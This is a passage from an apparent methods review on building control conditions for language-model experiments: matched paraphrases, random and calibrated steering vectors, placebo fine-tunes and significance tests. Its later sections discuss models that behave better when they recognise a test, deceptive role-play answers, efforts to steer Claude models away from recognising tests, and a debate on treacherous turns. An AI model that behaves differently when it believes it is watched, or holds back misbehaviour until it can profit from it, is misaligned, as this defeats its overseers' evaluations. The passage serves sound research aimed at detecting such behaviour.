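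The researchers compared how the two reminders affected the models' internal features, which they extracted with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations down into many components, few of them active at once). Both reminders changed features related to sentence structure and instructions. In another task, where the models rated how likely it was that two events were connected, only the real reminder substantially increased the features that the researchers associated with analysis and causal reasoning. Added length and generic instruction therefore do not explain that increase. But the comparison did not cover the models' choices. Any instruction to consider both groups might produce some of the 8 to 22 points, since it could lead a model to pay more attention to the smaller group.

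### Random rewriting

Other interventions reword a prompt without adding much to it. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) studied evaluation awareness, the tendency of models to behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. The team started with 371 role-play prompts and used a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a Llama model's activations to score how closely each prompt resembled real use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote seven versions of each prompt to make it sound more natural, and the team kept the highest-scoring version, or the original if none scored higher.

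The share of prompts that the probe classified as real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. When the team altered sentences at random, without using the probe to select among the results, the share was 15.1%, about one prompt more than before any changes. Random rewording therefore does not explain the higher probe scores.

Xiong and colleagues' main claim, though, is about behaviour. After the selected rewrites, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points across six models. The random rewrites served only to check the probe scores, so they give no estimate of how much rewording alone would reduce deception.

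They would also have missed a more serious rival explanation, that rewriting a prompt can change the task. One of the original prompts tells the model to play an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame, then has the manager ask why. In the rewritten version, the employee describes the situation in the first person and asks the model what to tell the manager. Claude 4.1 Opus answered the first prompt by inventing technical problems and the second by recommending honesty. The judging models classified the first answer as deceptive and the second as honest, but the model was playing a character who lies in the first and advising someone who is thinking of lying in the second.

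A control for this would turn the role-play into a request for advice while keeping the headings and formal structure that make a prompt look like a test. If deception fell just as much under that control, the prompt's apparent realism would not be the cause. The team audited all 371 rewrites by hand to check whether they kept the original intent, but this check could miss the change in the model's role, because the employee's intent is the same in both versions.

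### The token-matched paraphrase

Yang and colleagues chose a paraphrase as their main control because an experimenter can reword almost any prompt. They also controlled how much of the text each paraphrase changed. For the MedPerturb experiments, they went through these steps separately for every patient description and every edit:

1. Split the original and the edited text into tokens, and count the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing by the number of tokens in the original gives the target share.
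2. Ask a language model, in this case GPT-5.2, to paraphrase the original without altering its meaning, changing about that share of its tokens.
3. Measure the share that the paraphrase actually changed, and accept it if it is within 0.5 percentage points of the target.
4. Otherwise, tell the model what share it changed and ask again, for up to 50 attempts.
5. If no attempt comes close enough, use the closest one that does not exceed the target.

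In a few cases every attempt exceeded the target, and the team then asked for synonym replacements only.

In one 58-token message about arms that ache after a sneeze, the gender swap changed a single token, the "F" in "28F". The matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". Both texts differ from the original by 1.7%, but the paraphrase keeps the patient's gender the same.

Matching matters because larger paraphrases disturb a model more. The team gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama paraphrases that changed 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the tokens. Between the smallest and largest paraphrases, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on the question about managing at home and from 5% to 13% on the question about visiting a clinic. It stayed flat on the question about resources, which the model answered with "yes" for 99 of the 100 original descriptions. On these figures, if an experimenter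 compared an edit that changes 5% of a text with a paraphrase that changes 60%, the paraphrase's flip rate would be about eight points higher than that of a matched paraphrase, enough to hide a moderate effect. An unmatched control can just as easily create an apparent effect, as the irrelevant sentence did for the style edits.

The procedure worked well for small edits and poorly for large ones:

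| Target share of tokens | Paraphrases | Within 0.5 points of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 157 | 153 |
| 5–20% | 47 | 47 |
| Over 20% | 196 | 43 |

Nearly all the targets above 20% came from the two style edits. A target can exceed 100% because insertions count as changes. For example, the expressive version of the 58-token message about aching arms set a target of 222 changes, and the best paraphrase after 50 retries had 142. The 153 misses in this group fell short by an average of 27 percentage points, though a few extreme targets account for much of that. Half of the expressive-language paraphrases reached at least 97% of their targets.

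Every paraphrase that missed the target fell short of it, because the rule did not allow exceeding it. A control that changes too little makes the intervention look more distinctive than it is. Undersized paraphrases could therefore explain why an edit has a larger effect than its control, but not why it fails to have one. For this reason, the significant results for expressive language deserve less confidence than the null results for gender.

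As with deleted pixels, two edits that change the same number of words may not disturb the model equally, and the arrangement of the edited words might matter too. A gender swap changes pronouns throughout a text, but the paraphrases in the MedQA experiment each reworded a single sentence. Nobody knows whether concentrated edits disturb a language model more or less than scattered ones, but an experimenter can avoid the question by paraphrasing words in positions similar to those of the edited words. If the edit mostly replaces common words, the paraphrase should do the same, because an unusual synonym may disturb the model more than an ordinary one.

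Paraphrases can also change the meaning. In a medical description, even a slight rewording may alter how severe a symptom sounds. Such changes enlarge the control's effect and make a real effect of the intervention harder to detect. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude from their null results only that the edit is indistinguishable from this control.

### Measuring and testing the difference

The flip rate is easy to understand but discards most of the information in a model's answers. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer remains "yes" and the flip rate records nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities themselves. Let P(k) be the probability of answer k before the edit and Q(k) its probability afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

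KL(P‖Q) = Σ<sub>k</sub> P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it has no upper limit. It also depends on the order. With logarithms to base 2, the change from 95% to 85% has a KL divergence of 0.073, and the change from 85% to 95% has one of 0.101. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing both sets of probabilities with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

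JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With the same logarithms, the divergence always lies between 0 and 1. In the example, M gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and the divergence is 0.021 in either direction.

Every prompt now has two divergences, one between the original and the targeted edit and one between the original and the paraphrase. Subtracting the second from the first gives a difference for each prompt:

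Δ<sub>i</sub> = JSD(original<sub>i</sub>, edited<sub>i</sub>) − JSD(original<sub>i</sub>, paraphrased<sub>i</sub>)

A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is greater than zero. The pairing matters because some prompts are much easier to disturb than others. A prompt about a borderline patient may produce a large divergence under both edits, and the subtraction removes most of that shared sensitivity.

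A flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so it needs a different test. Yang and colleagues used a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly resampling the existing dataset. From N prompts they drew N at random with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They calculated the difference between the two flip rates on that sample and repeated this 1,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of samples in which the targeted edit flipped no more answers than the paraphrase. Each draw has to keep a prompt's two edits together, because drawing them separately would discard the pairing and make the difference look more uncertain than it is.

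Neither test shows which way the answers moved. When the experimenter has a prediction about that, a regression can test it. In the experiment on occupations, where the model judged whether a biography described a professor or a nurse, the equation was

Δ<sub>i</sub> = β d<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>

Here Δ<sub>i</sub> is the log-odds of "professor" for the gender-swapped biography minus the log-odds for the paraphrased one, d<sub>i</sub> is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male, and ε<sub>i</sub> is the remaining error. A negative β means the model is less likely to answer "professor" when the person is a woman.

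The measure can matter as much as the control. In simulations that added artificial effects to the Llama models' real answers, the two divergences reliably detected moderate effects on the clinic question, while the flip rate detected them barely more often than the 5% expected by chance. Two other whole-dataset measures of how well paired answers agree, mutual information and the phi coefficient, did no better. They failed completely on the smaller model's answers to the resources question, because that model almost always answered "yes" and so left almost no disagreement to measure.

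Computing the divergences requires the model's token probabilities, which some companies do not provide. For a long written answer, the probabilities of the next token also reveal little about the content. In either case, an experimenter can classify a sample of complete answers from each condition and compare how often each class occurs, though this takes many more runs.

### Which effects survived

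Yang and colleagues applied five measures to each of the 24 combinations in MedPerturb, for 120 tests in total. To correct for multiple tests, they divided the usual 0.05 threshold by 12, the number of edit-question combinations for each model and measure. This threshold gives an expected number of about 0.5 false positives across all 120 tests.

Five tests were significant against the matched paraphrase, all for expressive language in the 8-billion-parameter model. Three were on the question about managing at home and two on the question about visiting a clinic, so they are better counted as two effects, each detected by more than one measure. The earlier analysis of MedPerturb had reported that gender and style edits influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Here, neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question, by any measure, in either model, though with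 only 100 descriptions the tests could have missed a small effect.

The team also re-examined DiscrimEval, a dataset of scenarios in which a model recommends yes or no on a decision about a person. They used 70 scenarios that state the person's race, gender and age, and compared 14 demographic variations with a white, 60-year-old man. None of the variations had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase in either model, although the differences looked substantial before this control. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, making the person Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, and making the person 100 years old lowered them by 0.72. These results do not contradict the findings of the original audit, which used Claude 2.0.

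The DiscrimEval result is less conclusive than it looks, because all the tests compared the size of the changes and ignored their direction. If changing the person's race raised the log-odds of "yes" by one unit in every scenario, while a paraphrase raised them by one unit in half the scenarios and lowered them by one unit in the rest, the typical divergence would be about the same. The tests would find no difference, even though only the first pattern consistently favours one group. Yang and colleagues did not use their regression here because it suits a change with two opposite directions better than a set of categories compared with one reference person. A simpler directed test would compare the average signed shift under each demographic change with the average signed shift under its paraphrase. The existing tests show that the demographic edits did not disturb the models significantly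 more than paraphrases did, but not whether the edits pushed decisions consistently one way.

The occupation experiment shows how much the direction of changed answers can matter. It used 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase. But the regression gave a β of about −0.49, so making a person female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. The smaller Qwen3-8B gave −0.52. Neither estimate is plausibly due to chance, and replacing the paraphrase with an irrelevant sentence barely changed them.

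So few answers flipped because the models were usually very confident. Their log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20 across biographies, so a shift of half a unit changes the answer only for a biography already close to the boundary. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for the smaller model was not significant (p = 0.093), although β remained clearly negative. A team that measured only flips there might have concluded that the model was unbiased. A half-unit shift would rarely change the classification of a typical biography in this collection, but it could affect many people in an application where most cases are borderline.

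### Withholding or swapping the suspected cause

A paraphrase keeps the suspected cause and changes the text around it. An experimenter can also remove the suspected cause and keep as much of the other text as possible. Mai and colleagues did this by cutting the number of statements about the larger animal community to 13, the same as for the smaller one. They made the equivalent change in a similar task about choosing between two companies. They tested four models on both tasks, and in six of the eight cases the model then chose the originally smaller group between 40% and 60% of the time. This suggests that most of the original preference came from the difference in the number of statements, not from the animals' names or the particular deeds.

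Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, used the same approach to examine models that predict the results of clinical trials. A model could predict a trial fairly well without understanding the treatment, for example by learning how patients with a given disease usually respond. Koyun therefore measured how much each model's predictions improved when it knew which treatment the trial was testing. The test covered 878 comparisons between a treatment group and a comparison group, taken from 655 trials whose results became public in 2023 or later. One version of each model received the full description of the trial. A "blind" version received the disease, the outcome, the eligibility rules, the trial's design and the type of comparison group, but nothing that identified the treatment. The measure was

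interventional skill = 1 − MSE<sub>full</sub> / MSE<sub>blind</sub>

where MSE is the mean squared error of the predicted difference between the groups. A positive value means that knowing the treatment helped.

Given the full description, Claude Sonnet 5 removed 57% of the squared error left by predicting the average result of earlier trials. With the treatment omitted from the description, it still removed 46%. The remaining errors are 43% and 54%, so its interventional skill is 1 − 0.43/0.54, or about 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.31). Most of its apparent success therefore did not depend on information about the treatment. A gradient-boosting model (a combination of many small decision trees) that Koyun trained on earlier trials removed 21% of the error with the full description and 30% without the treatment, for an interventional skill of −0.12. Information about the treatment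 made this model's predictions worse, even though its overall accuracy looked respectable.

Koyun trained the blind version of the gradient-boosting model from scratch on descriptions without the treatment, much as ROAR retrains an image classifier on altered images, so missing information was normal for that version. Koyun did not train the language models this way. Their input had a marker in place of each treatment detail, and the marker itself may have increased their errors, apart from any effect of the missing information. That would make the measured interventional skill too high.

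Leakage has the opposite effect. A trial's disease, outcome and eligibility rules often suggest what sort of drug it is testing. A language model identified the class of drug from the blind description 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, so the blind version still contained some of the information about the drug that it was meant to leave out. Koyun therefore treats interventional skill as a lower bound, though that is safe only if the markers themselves did little harm.

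Swapping the cause avoids the markers, because the altered prompt is as complete as the original. When Koyun exchanged the treatment and comparison groups, Claude's prediction changed sign in 86% of cases. Substituting an unrelated drug produced larger errors than withholding the drug. If withholding the drug had caused errors only because the markers confused Claude, a complete description with the wrong drug should have produced smaller errors. The pattern suggests that Claude used the drug's identity to predict the result.

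It could have done so by remembering published results or by knowing what the drug does, and neither withholding nor swapping can distinguish the two. Koyun examined this with Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data has a documented cutoff, using 217 comparisons from trials completed after that date. The model's interventional skill was 0.01 (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.12). Its skill on the full set of trials was 0.08, which lies inside that interval, so the newer trials neither confirm nor rule out memorisation.

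## Building a control for changes inside the model

Researchers can also leave the prompt alone and edit the model's activations (the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next) or change its weights through further training. Both changes cause a distribution shift even when the prompt resembles the training data, because the layers after the edit receive activations that rarely or never occurred in training.

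The simplest edit to activations is steering. If h is the activation vector at some layer and v is a vector the experimenter has chosen, steering replaces h with

h′ = h + a v

where a sets the strength. A negative a pushes the activations away from v. *Neural FOXP2*, by Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), steers a model towards Hindi with a vector that runs from a typical English activation to a typical Hindi one.

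Many language models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer's main computations, which is one reason any large v disturbs them. Suppose h has a length of 10, and the experimenter adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The sum has a length of about 14.1, so after rescaling, everything h contained is only 71% as strong as before. The next layer receives a weaker version of the prompt's content along with an unusual amount of v, whatever v represents. Small edits can also do great damage. Saha and colleagues cite evidence that corrupting a few outlying weights can destroy a model's behaviour.

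Removing a vector works differently. If v has a length of 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (h · v) v

which deletes whatever part of h lies along v. A random v in a model with 4,096 activation dimensions accounts, on average, for 1/4,096 of the squared length of h, so removing it changes almost nothing. A vector that represents something important may account for far more. A team that removes a vector to stop a model from recognising tests should therefore not use a purely random vector as its control. A better control is a vector along which the model's activations are normally about as large.

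### What the control can match

An experimenter can make two internal edits equal in several ways, and each leaves something unmatched.

| Matched property | How to match it | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Vector length | Add a random vector of the same length | How strongly later layers respond |
| Change in output entropy | Adjust the control's strength until the next-token probabilities become equally more or less evenly spread | Which tokens gain probability |
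| KL divergence from the original output | Adjust the strength until the probabilities have moved equally far | The direction in which they moved |
| Capability lost | Adjust the strength until benchmark scores fall equally | Which abilities suffered, including any the benchmark omits |

Length is the easiest property to match because the experimenter only has to rescale a random vector. The resulting control is often weak because very little of a random vector lies along any one direction that matters to the output. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 0.016. The chosen vector usually comes from activations that differ between two kinds of prompt, so it is much more likely to lie along a direction that matters.

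The entropy control in *Neural FOXP2* addresses a more specific alternative explanation, that an edit merely makes the model less certain. Saha and colleagues measure the total probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English tokens at the start of an answer. If English tokens have 90% of the probability and Hindi tokens 5%, an edit that only reduces certainty might change these figures to 60% and 25%. The gap would shrink from 85 percentage points to 35 with no mechanism specific to Hindi, and a control that raises entropy by the same amount would reveal this. But entropy doesn't depend on which token has which probability, so if three answers go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 20%, 70% and 10%, the entropy stays the same even though the preferred answer changes.

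KL divergence would register that change, but not its direction. Going from an even split between two answers to 80–20 gives the same divergence as going to 20–80. The choice of prompts also matters. If the target outcome is a yes-or-no answer, matching KL divergence on the same questions used to measure it forces the control to change the answers about as much as the intervention does. Comparing flip rates would then be almost meaningless, although comparing directions would still work. Matching on unrelated prompts avoids this problem.

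To match capability loss, a team can run the control at a range of strengths, plot the benchmark score against strength, and choose the strength at which the score equals the intervention's. It should then confirm the match on new questions. With 1,000 questions and a score near 70%, sampling error alone is about 1.4 points, so the first match may be partly luck. This method controls for general capability loss, but two models with the same score may have lost different abilities. For example, one may have become worse at following long instructions and the other at arithmetic.

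None of these controls tests whether v represents what the team thinks it does. A vector that appears to represent Hindi might instead represent the Devanagari script. Saha and colleagues therefore call for controls that change the script, including transliteration, which writes Hindi in Latin letters.

### How weak a random vector can be

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested steering against several of these controls. They studied how language models decide whether to act, for example by calling a software tool. A model can do badly at this because it cannot tell when a tool is needed, or because it can tell but is too reluctant or too eager. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. Let H be the share of cases in which the model acts when it should, and F the share in which it acts when it should not.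 Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. The *sensitivity*, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of case. The *criterion*, c, measures its reluctance to act. A model with H = 69% and F = 31% has a d′ of 1 and a c of 0. If the rates rise to 84% and 50%, d′ is still 1 but c falls to −0.5, so the model has become more willing to act without becoming better or worse at judging when to.

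The team wanted to change c without changing d′. They asked each of 16 open models whether it would be wise to use a given tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a dangerously wet room. They trained a linear classifier to predict the model's own yes-or-no answers from its activations about 60% of the way through the network, and used the classifier's weights as the steering vector. They then steered the models on 600 examples from When2Call, a benchmark in which half the requests need a tool call. For each model, they chose the steering strength that made it most likely to act while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value.

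Eleven of the 16 models became significantly more willing to act. In Mistral-Small-24B, for instance, the share of requests that led to a tool call rose from 37% to 55%. The team then applied three further tests:

- The shift in c had to be at least three times the largest shift from three control vectors of the same length, two of them random and one at right angles to the steering vector.
- At least half of the shift had to remain after the team removed from the steering vector any part that lay along vectors for refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and general engagement.
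- The shift had to grow steadily with the strength of the steering.

Only four of the 11 models passed all three tests. Five failed the comparison with the control vectors, and in one of these, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a control vector had as large an effect as the steering vector. The other two, gemma-3-12b and Llama-3.3-70B, easily passed the first two tests, so they must have failed the third. A significant difference from the unsteered model was therefore poor evidence that the chosen vector mattered.

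Three control vectors are also too few to estimate how often a random vector would have an effect this large. If the steering vector were no different from the controls, it would still have the largest effect of the four a quarter of the time. The threefold requirement makes the test stricter, but its error rate is unknown. With 19 random vectors, the chance of the steering vector having the largest effect by luck would fall to one in 20.

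Searching for the best strength creates another bias, because the best of several noisy results usually overstates the true effect. Dong and colleagues checked for this in five models by choosing the strength on half of the examples and measuring its effect on the other half. The shift persisted in four models but not reliably in phi-4, where it had been smallest. Control vectors should go through the same search, or the intervention will have more chances to succeed than the controls.

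In another experiment, the team trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, so that the change in willingness to act became part of the weights. The control was a copy steered with a random vector of the same length. Before relying on it, the team measured how far each vector moved the model's preference between "Yes" and "No", in logits:

| Model | Random vector of the same length | Chosen vector | Random as a share of chosen |
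|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.08 | 3.24 | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.18 | 18.70 | 6% |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.46 | 4.22 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.31 | 2.48 | 13% |

The random vectors matched the chosen ones in length but disturbed the answers only 2% to 13% as much, which the paper calls a weak control. The team therefore strengthened two random vectors for each model, aiming to disturb the answers as much on average as the chosen vector did.

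Four of these eight stronger vectors left the model's willingness to act roughly unchanged. In gemma-3-12b, the chosen vector lowered the evidence the model needed to say "Yes" half the time from 2.50 to 0.83, on a scale from −3 to 3. With the two random vectors, it was 2.87 and 2.53. This is much better evidence than comparing vectors of equal length. The chosen vector moved preferences for "Yes" consistently in one direction, while a random vector can raise some and lower others by similar amounts.

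The other four random vectors made the model give the same answer to every question before they matched the chosen vector's disturbance. In Qwen3-8B, one produced only "No" and the other only "Yes". A model that does this has no measurable ability to tell good uses of a tool from bad ones, so it cannot serve as a benign-shift control. The original random vectors were too weak for Qwen3-8B, and the stronger ones destroyed the ability under study. An experimenter could try weaker steering, or a control vector drawn from the directions in which activations normally vary.

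### Control vectors that represent something else

A random vector usually represents nothing in particular, so comparing against even a well-matched one cannot show that the chosen vector works for the stated reason. Suppose a team finds that strengthening features for scheming makes a model more aware that it is being evaluated. If strengthening features for sycophancy has about the same effect, the result does not support a special link between scheming and evaluation awareness, even if random vectors have no effect. The team needs control vectors that represent other concepts the model may treat as similar to scheming.

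A control can also retain too much of the intervention. Angular Steering rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector to them. In one model it still worked when the plane was partly random, perhaps because the non-random part was enough. A control should contain none of the chosen direction, and the experimenter can check this by measuring how much of that direction lies within the control plane.

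Dong and colleagues had to rule out a more specific alternative explanation, that a model saying "Yes" more often may just prefer that word. They reversed the questions, for example by asking "Is using the tool a mistake?" A model that has become more willing to act should now say "No" more often, whereas a preference for "Yes" will make a model appear less willing to act.

After training on its steered copy, Qwen3-8B chose to act 30 points more often under the original wording and 11 points less often under the reversed wordings. The average of the two changes, about 9 points, is the part independent of wording. Half the difference between them, about 20 points, is the preference for "Yes". In all four models, most of the shift reversed with the wording. The random-vector controls had changed neither part, so they did not reveal this dependence on wording.

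To test whether anything besides the preference for "Yes" carried over to other tasks, the team built another control. They added a constant to the logits of "Yes" in the original model, chosen so that it said "Yes" as often as the steered copy, and trained a student to imitate this yes-biased copy. They then tested two of the models on two benchmarks where "Yes" is not a possible answer. In every training run, the student of the steered copy became more willing to act than the student of the yes-biased copy, so some of the effect does concern action. In Qwen3-8B, however, the yes-biased student's shift was half to three quarters as large. If the team had used a random vector of the same length as the control instead, they would have credited the whole shift to the steering vector's effect on willingness to act.

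### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so Anthropic has tried steering its Claude models away from that recognition during tests of alignment and dangerous capabilities. It derived the steering vectors from contrasts between paired prompts and from sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluation awareness, and used random vectors as controls.

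In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the suppression increased misaligned behaviour. In a later Claude model, it made the model say less often that it was being tested, but misaligned behaviour changed little. The later model's good behaviour may have depended less on recognising tests. Alternatively, the steering may have removed the mentions but left much of the recognition, or it may have impaired abilities the model would have needed to misbehave.

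*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* gives some reason to think that suppression may be incomplete. The researchers trained a model to act differently under evaluation, then strengthened an internal signal associated with recognising evaluation. The model behaved more as it did in tests, without a proportional increase in how often it mentioned being tested. A fall in such mentions may therefore overstate how much recognition a steering vector has removed.

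The same researchers tried four steering strategies from Claude model cards on Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. Only the contrast between fictional and real situations transferred, and it changed the model's harmfulness as well as its awareness of being tested. Comparing it with a random vector would not reveal this link. If suppressing awareness with the fictional-versus-real vector increased harmful answers, the team would not know whether the model had stopped recognising the test or the vector had affected harmfulness directly. One remedy is to remove any part of the vector that lies along a separately measured harmfulness direction, as Dong and colleagues did for refusal and sycophancy.

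Before steering with a vector, an experimenter can check whether it distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* measures this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance. The vector scored about 0.99 on new questions with the same framings as in training, but about 0.81 on new framings with matched formats. The controls, which included random vectors, prompt length and formatting, scored up to about 0.64. The drop from 0.99 suggests that much of the vector's success came from superficial features of the prompts. The score of 0.81 supports a real but modest link to recognising tests, but it does not show what happens when the vector is added or removed.

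Steering might also alert a model to the test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers injected the representation of a known concept into a model's activations. In some conditions, models detected the injected concept and identified it correctly. A model that detects tampering could reasonably infer that it is being tested. A random vector controls for this only if the model is as likely to detect meaningless vectors as meaningful ones, so it helps to also test a vector for an unrelated concept, such as a type of food, at a similar strength.

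In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem steered open reasoning models towards and away from test awareness while monitoring their performance on other tasks. The effect on safety behaviour differed between models, so a result for one model does not reliably predict the result for another.

Steering in both directions also provides a rough check on general damage. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests when unmodified, 84% when steered towards test awareness and 60% when steered away from it by the same amount. The two steered conditions average 72%, which is 8 points below the unmodified model, and each is 12 points from that average. If steering does the same general damage in both directions, that damage accounts for the 8 points and test awareness for the 12 points in each direction. This assumption may fail, particularly near 100%, where refusals have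 little room to rise. But similar drops in refusals in both directions would suggest general damage.

### Does an equal performance cost settle the matter?

Even if random vectors of the right length show no effect, suppressing test awareness may reduce the model's ability more than they do. On the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that this loss could hide misaligned behaviour, because misbehaviour that matters probably requires high intelligence, some of which an edited model may have lost. The reply was that researchers could calibrate control vectors to cause the same loss of performance, and so separate the effect of suppressed awareness from that of reduced ability.

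The objector accepted that this might reveal problems in the weakened model, but not in the most capable one, because nobody can apply the edit to a frontier model without making it less capable. Let m(s, r) be the rate of misbehaviour at ability s, where r is 1 if the model recognises the test and 0 if it does not. With s₀ for the original ability and s₁ for the reduced one, the experiment measures

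- m(s₀, 1) in the unmodified model,
- m(s₁, 1) in the control with equal performance cost,
- m(s₁, 0) in the model with suppressed awareness.

Subtracting the second from the third gives the effect of awareness at the reduced ability. The developer wants to know m(s₀, 0), the rate at full ability when the model does not recognise the test, but no arm measures it.

Thomas Kwa proposed to bridge the gap by extrapolation. He expected misalignment rates to be "locally linear in intelligence", so that over a small range

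m(s₀, 0) ≈ m(s₁, 0) + k (s₀ − s₁)

where k is the increase in misbehaviour per unit of ability. Suppose the edited model misbehaves in 4% of tests and has lost 3 points on a benchmark. If misbehaviour rises by half a percentage point for each benchmark point, the full model's rate would be 5.5%. If it might rise by as much as 2 percentage points, the upper bound is 10%. For Kwa, the experiment is useful if the performance cost is small enough to give an acceptable upper bound. He suggested that the cost should ideally be less than the difference between one generation of models and the next.

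The objector did not expect the rate to follow a straight line. A model might behave well until it is capable enough to gain something by misbehaving, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. The rate could then be zero on both sides of s₁ and high at s₀. Experiments on weakened models would give k = 0 and an upper bound near zero, which would be far too low. The objector thought there was a decent chance that a single new model would cross such a threshold, but conceded that checking for gradual change was better than nothing.

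The objector also worried that even calibrated controls might alter performance in ways that are hard to measure. Kwa replied that this concern seemed valid but was outside his area. He declined to argue about treacherous turns and agreed that current alignment evaluations have many problems.

*Safetywashing* (2024) indirectly supports the premise that capability affects safety scores. It compares common safety benchmarks with a single measure of general capability that accounts for about 70% of chat models' performance across benchmarks. If a safety score correlates strongly with this measure, a loss of capability might change the score even if the intervention had not affected the intended mechanism. However, these correlations come from comparing different models, so they cannot determine k for one model under increasing damage.

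A control matched for performance loss is therefore more informative when misbehaviour rises than when it stays the same. If the model with suppressed awareness misbehaves more than an equally weakened control, loss of general ability is an unlikely explanation. If neither misbehaves, both may lack the ability to do so. A team can make a null result more useful by repeating the comparison at several edit strengths and checking whether misbehaviour increases as the performance loss approaches zero. A threshold could still lie between the weakest edit and the unmodified model, but that range would be narrower.

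### Placebo fine-tunes

When the intervention is further training, the control is a placebo fine-tune. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, recommend placebo controls to separate an intervention's effect from the general drift that any training can cause.

In a medical example, the placebo was a fine-tune on correct medical advice. It reportedly raised the measured behaviour by 7.5 points (interval −4.3 to 18.3), and the target fine-tune's change minus the placebo's was −25.8 points. If that is a simple difference, the target fine-tune lowered the behaviour by 18.3 points.

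The placebo's interval includes zero but extends to 18.3 points, so training on medical text may still have caused drift as large as the target fine-tune's own change, in the opposite direction. If the target's change is held fixed, the specific effect could be anywhere from −14.0 points, if the drift was −4.3, to −36.6, if it was 18.3. Drift within this range could not explain the whole change, but the size of the specific effect remains very uncertain. The real range is wider because these limits ignore the uncertainty in the target's own score.

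Correct medical advice is a sensible placebo for a claim about incorrect advice because the two datasets can share the same subject and style, but they may still change the weights by different amounts. A competent model probably already gives correct advice, so training on it may change the model little, while incorrect advice contradicts what the model has learned and may require much larger changes. The team can check this by measuring how much each fine-tune changes the model's output on unrelated prompts. If the placebo changes it much less, a longer placebo fine-tune may give a closer match, but the two fine-tunes would no longer have the same number of training steps.

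Another way to build a placebo is to shuffle the answers in the training data. Dong and colleagues did this in a further experiment that trained their four models on correct answers to the questions about tools. For the placebo, they shuffled the answers only within groups of similar questions, which preserved the prompts, the format, the number of training steps and the share of "Yes" answers but removed the link between the situation and the right answer.

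Training on correct answers raised accuracy on new questions by 17 to 24 points, while training on shuffled answers lowered it by 4 to 7. The shuffled data was therefore harmful, perhaps because it contradicted what the models had already learned. In seven of the 12 training runs with shuffled answers, the team could no longer estimate how much evidence the model needed before acting, and in three of those the model gave the same answer every time. Subtracting the control's results from the intervention's would add the damage from shuffled answers to the apparent benefit of correct ones. Only the comparison with the untrained model shows that most of the difference was a real gain.

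The same control was more useful on other benchmarks. Training on correct answers changed both d′ and c, but in different directions in different models, and training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size. Without the control, the team might have taken some of these changes as evidence that the training had transferred to new tasks.

The experiment with steered copies had the opposite weakness. Its placebo students imitated a copy steered by a random vector, and this copy answered almost exactly as the original model did. They saw the same questions for the same number of steps but had almost nothing new to learn, so the placebo did not match the amount of learning.

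Dong and colleagues trained each condition three times with different random seeds to average out training noise. A team that gets an interval as wide as the medical placebo's should first find the source of the variation. If it comes from differences between training runs, quadrupling the number of runs would roughly halve the width. If it comes mostly from the choice of test questions, the team would need a larger test set, because more runs would barely help.

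## Checking that the control is benign and the test can detect an effect

An experimenter can test the assumptions behind a benign-shift control. A paraphrase might change the meaning of a medical note, and a random vector might barely disturb the model. The statistical test might miss real effects or detect an effect in every comparison. The table gives a check for each failure.

| Check | How to carry it out | Sign of failure | Consequence of failure |
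|---|---|---|---|
| The control leaves the mechanism alone | Measure the mechanism directly under the control | A paraphrase changes which gender the model attributes to the patient | Subtracting the control removes part of a real effect |
| The control disturbs the model by the intended amount | Compare how much the control and the intervention change outputs unrelated to the mechanism | One changes them much more than the other | A weak control creates an apparent effect and a strong one hides a real effect |
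| The test detects a known effect | Run it on a change that must matter, a *positive control* | The change has no more effect than the benign shift | A null result is uninformative |
| The test finds nothing where there is nothing to find | Run it on a change that should not matter, a *negative control* | The result is significant | A positive result may be false |

A negative control in this sense takes the intervention's place in the comparison with the benign-shift control, and the experimenter expects to find no difference.

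### A question with a known answer

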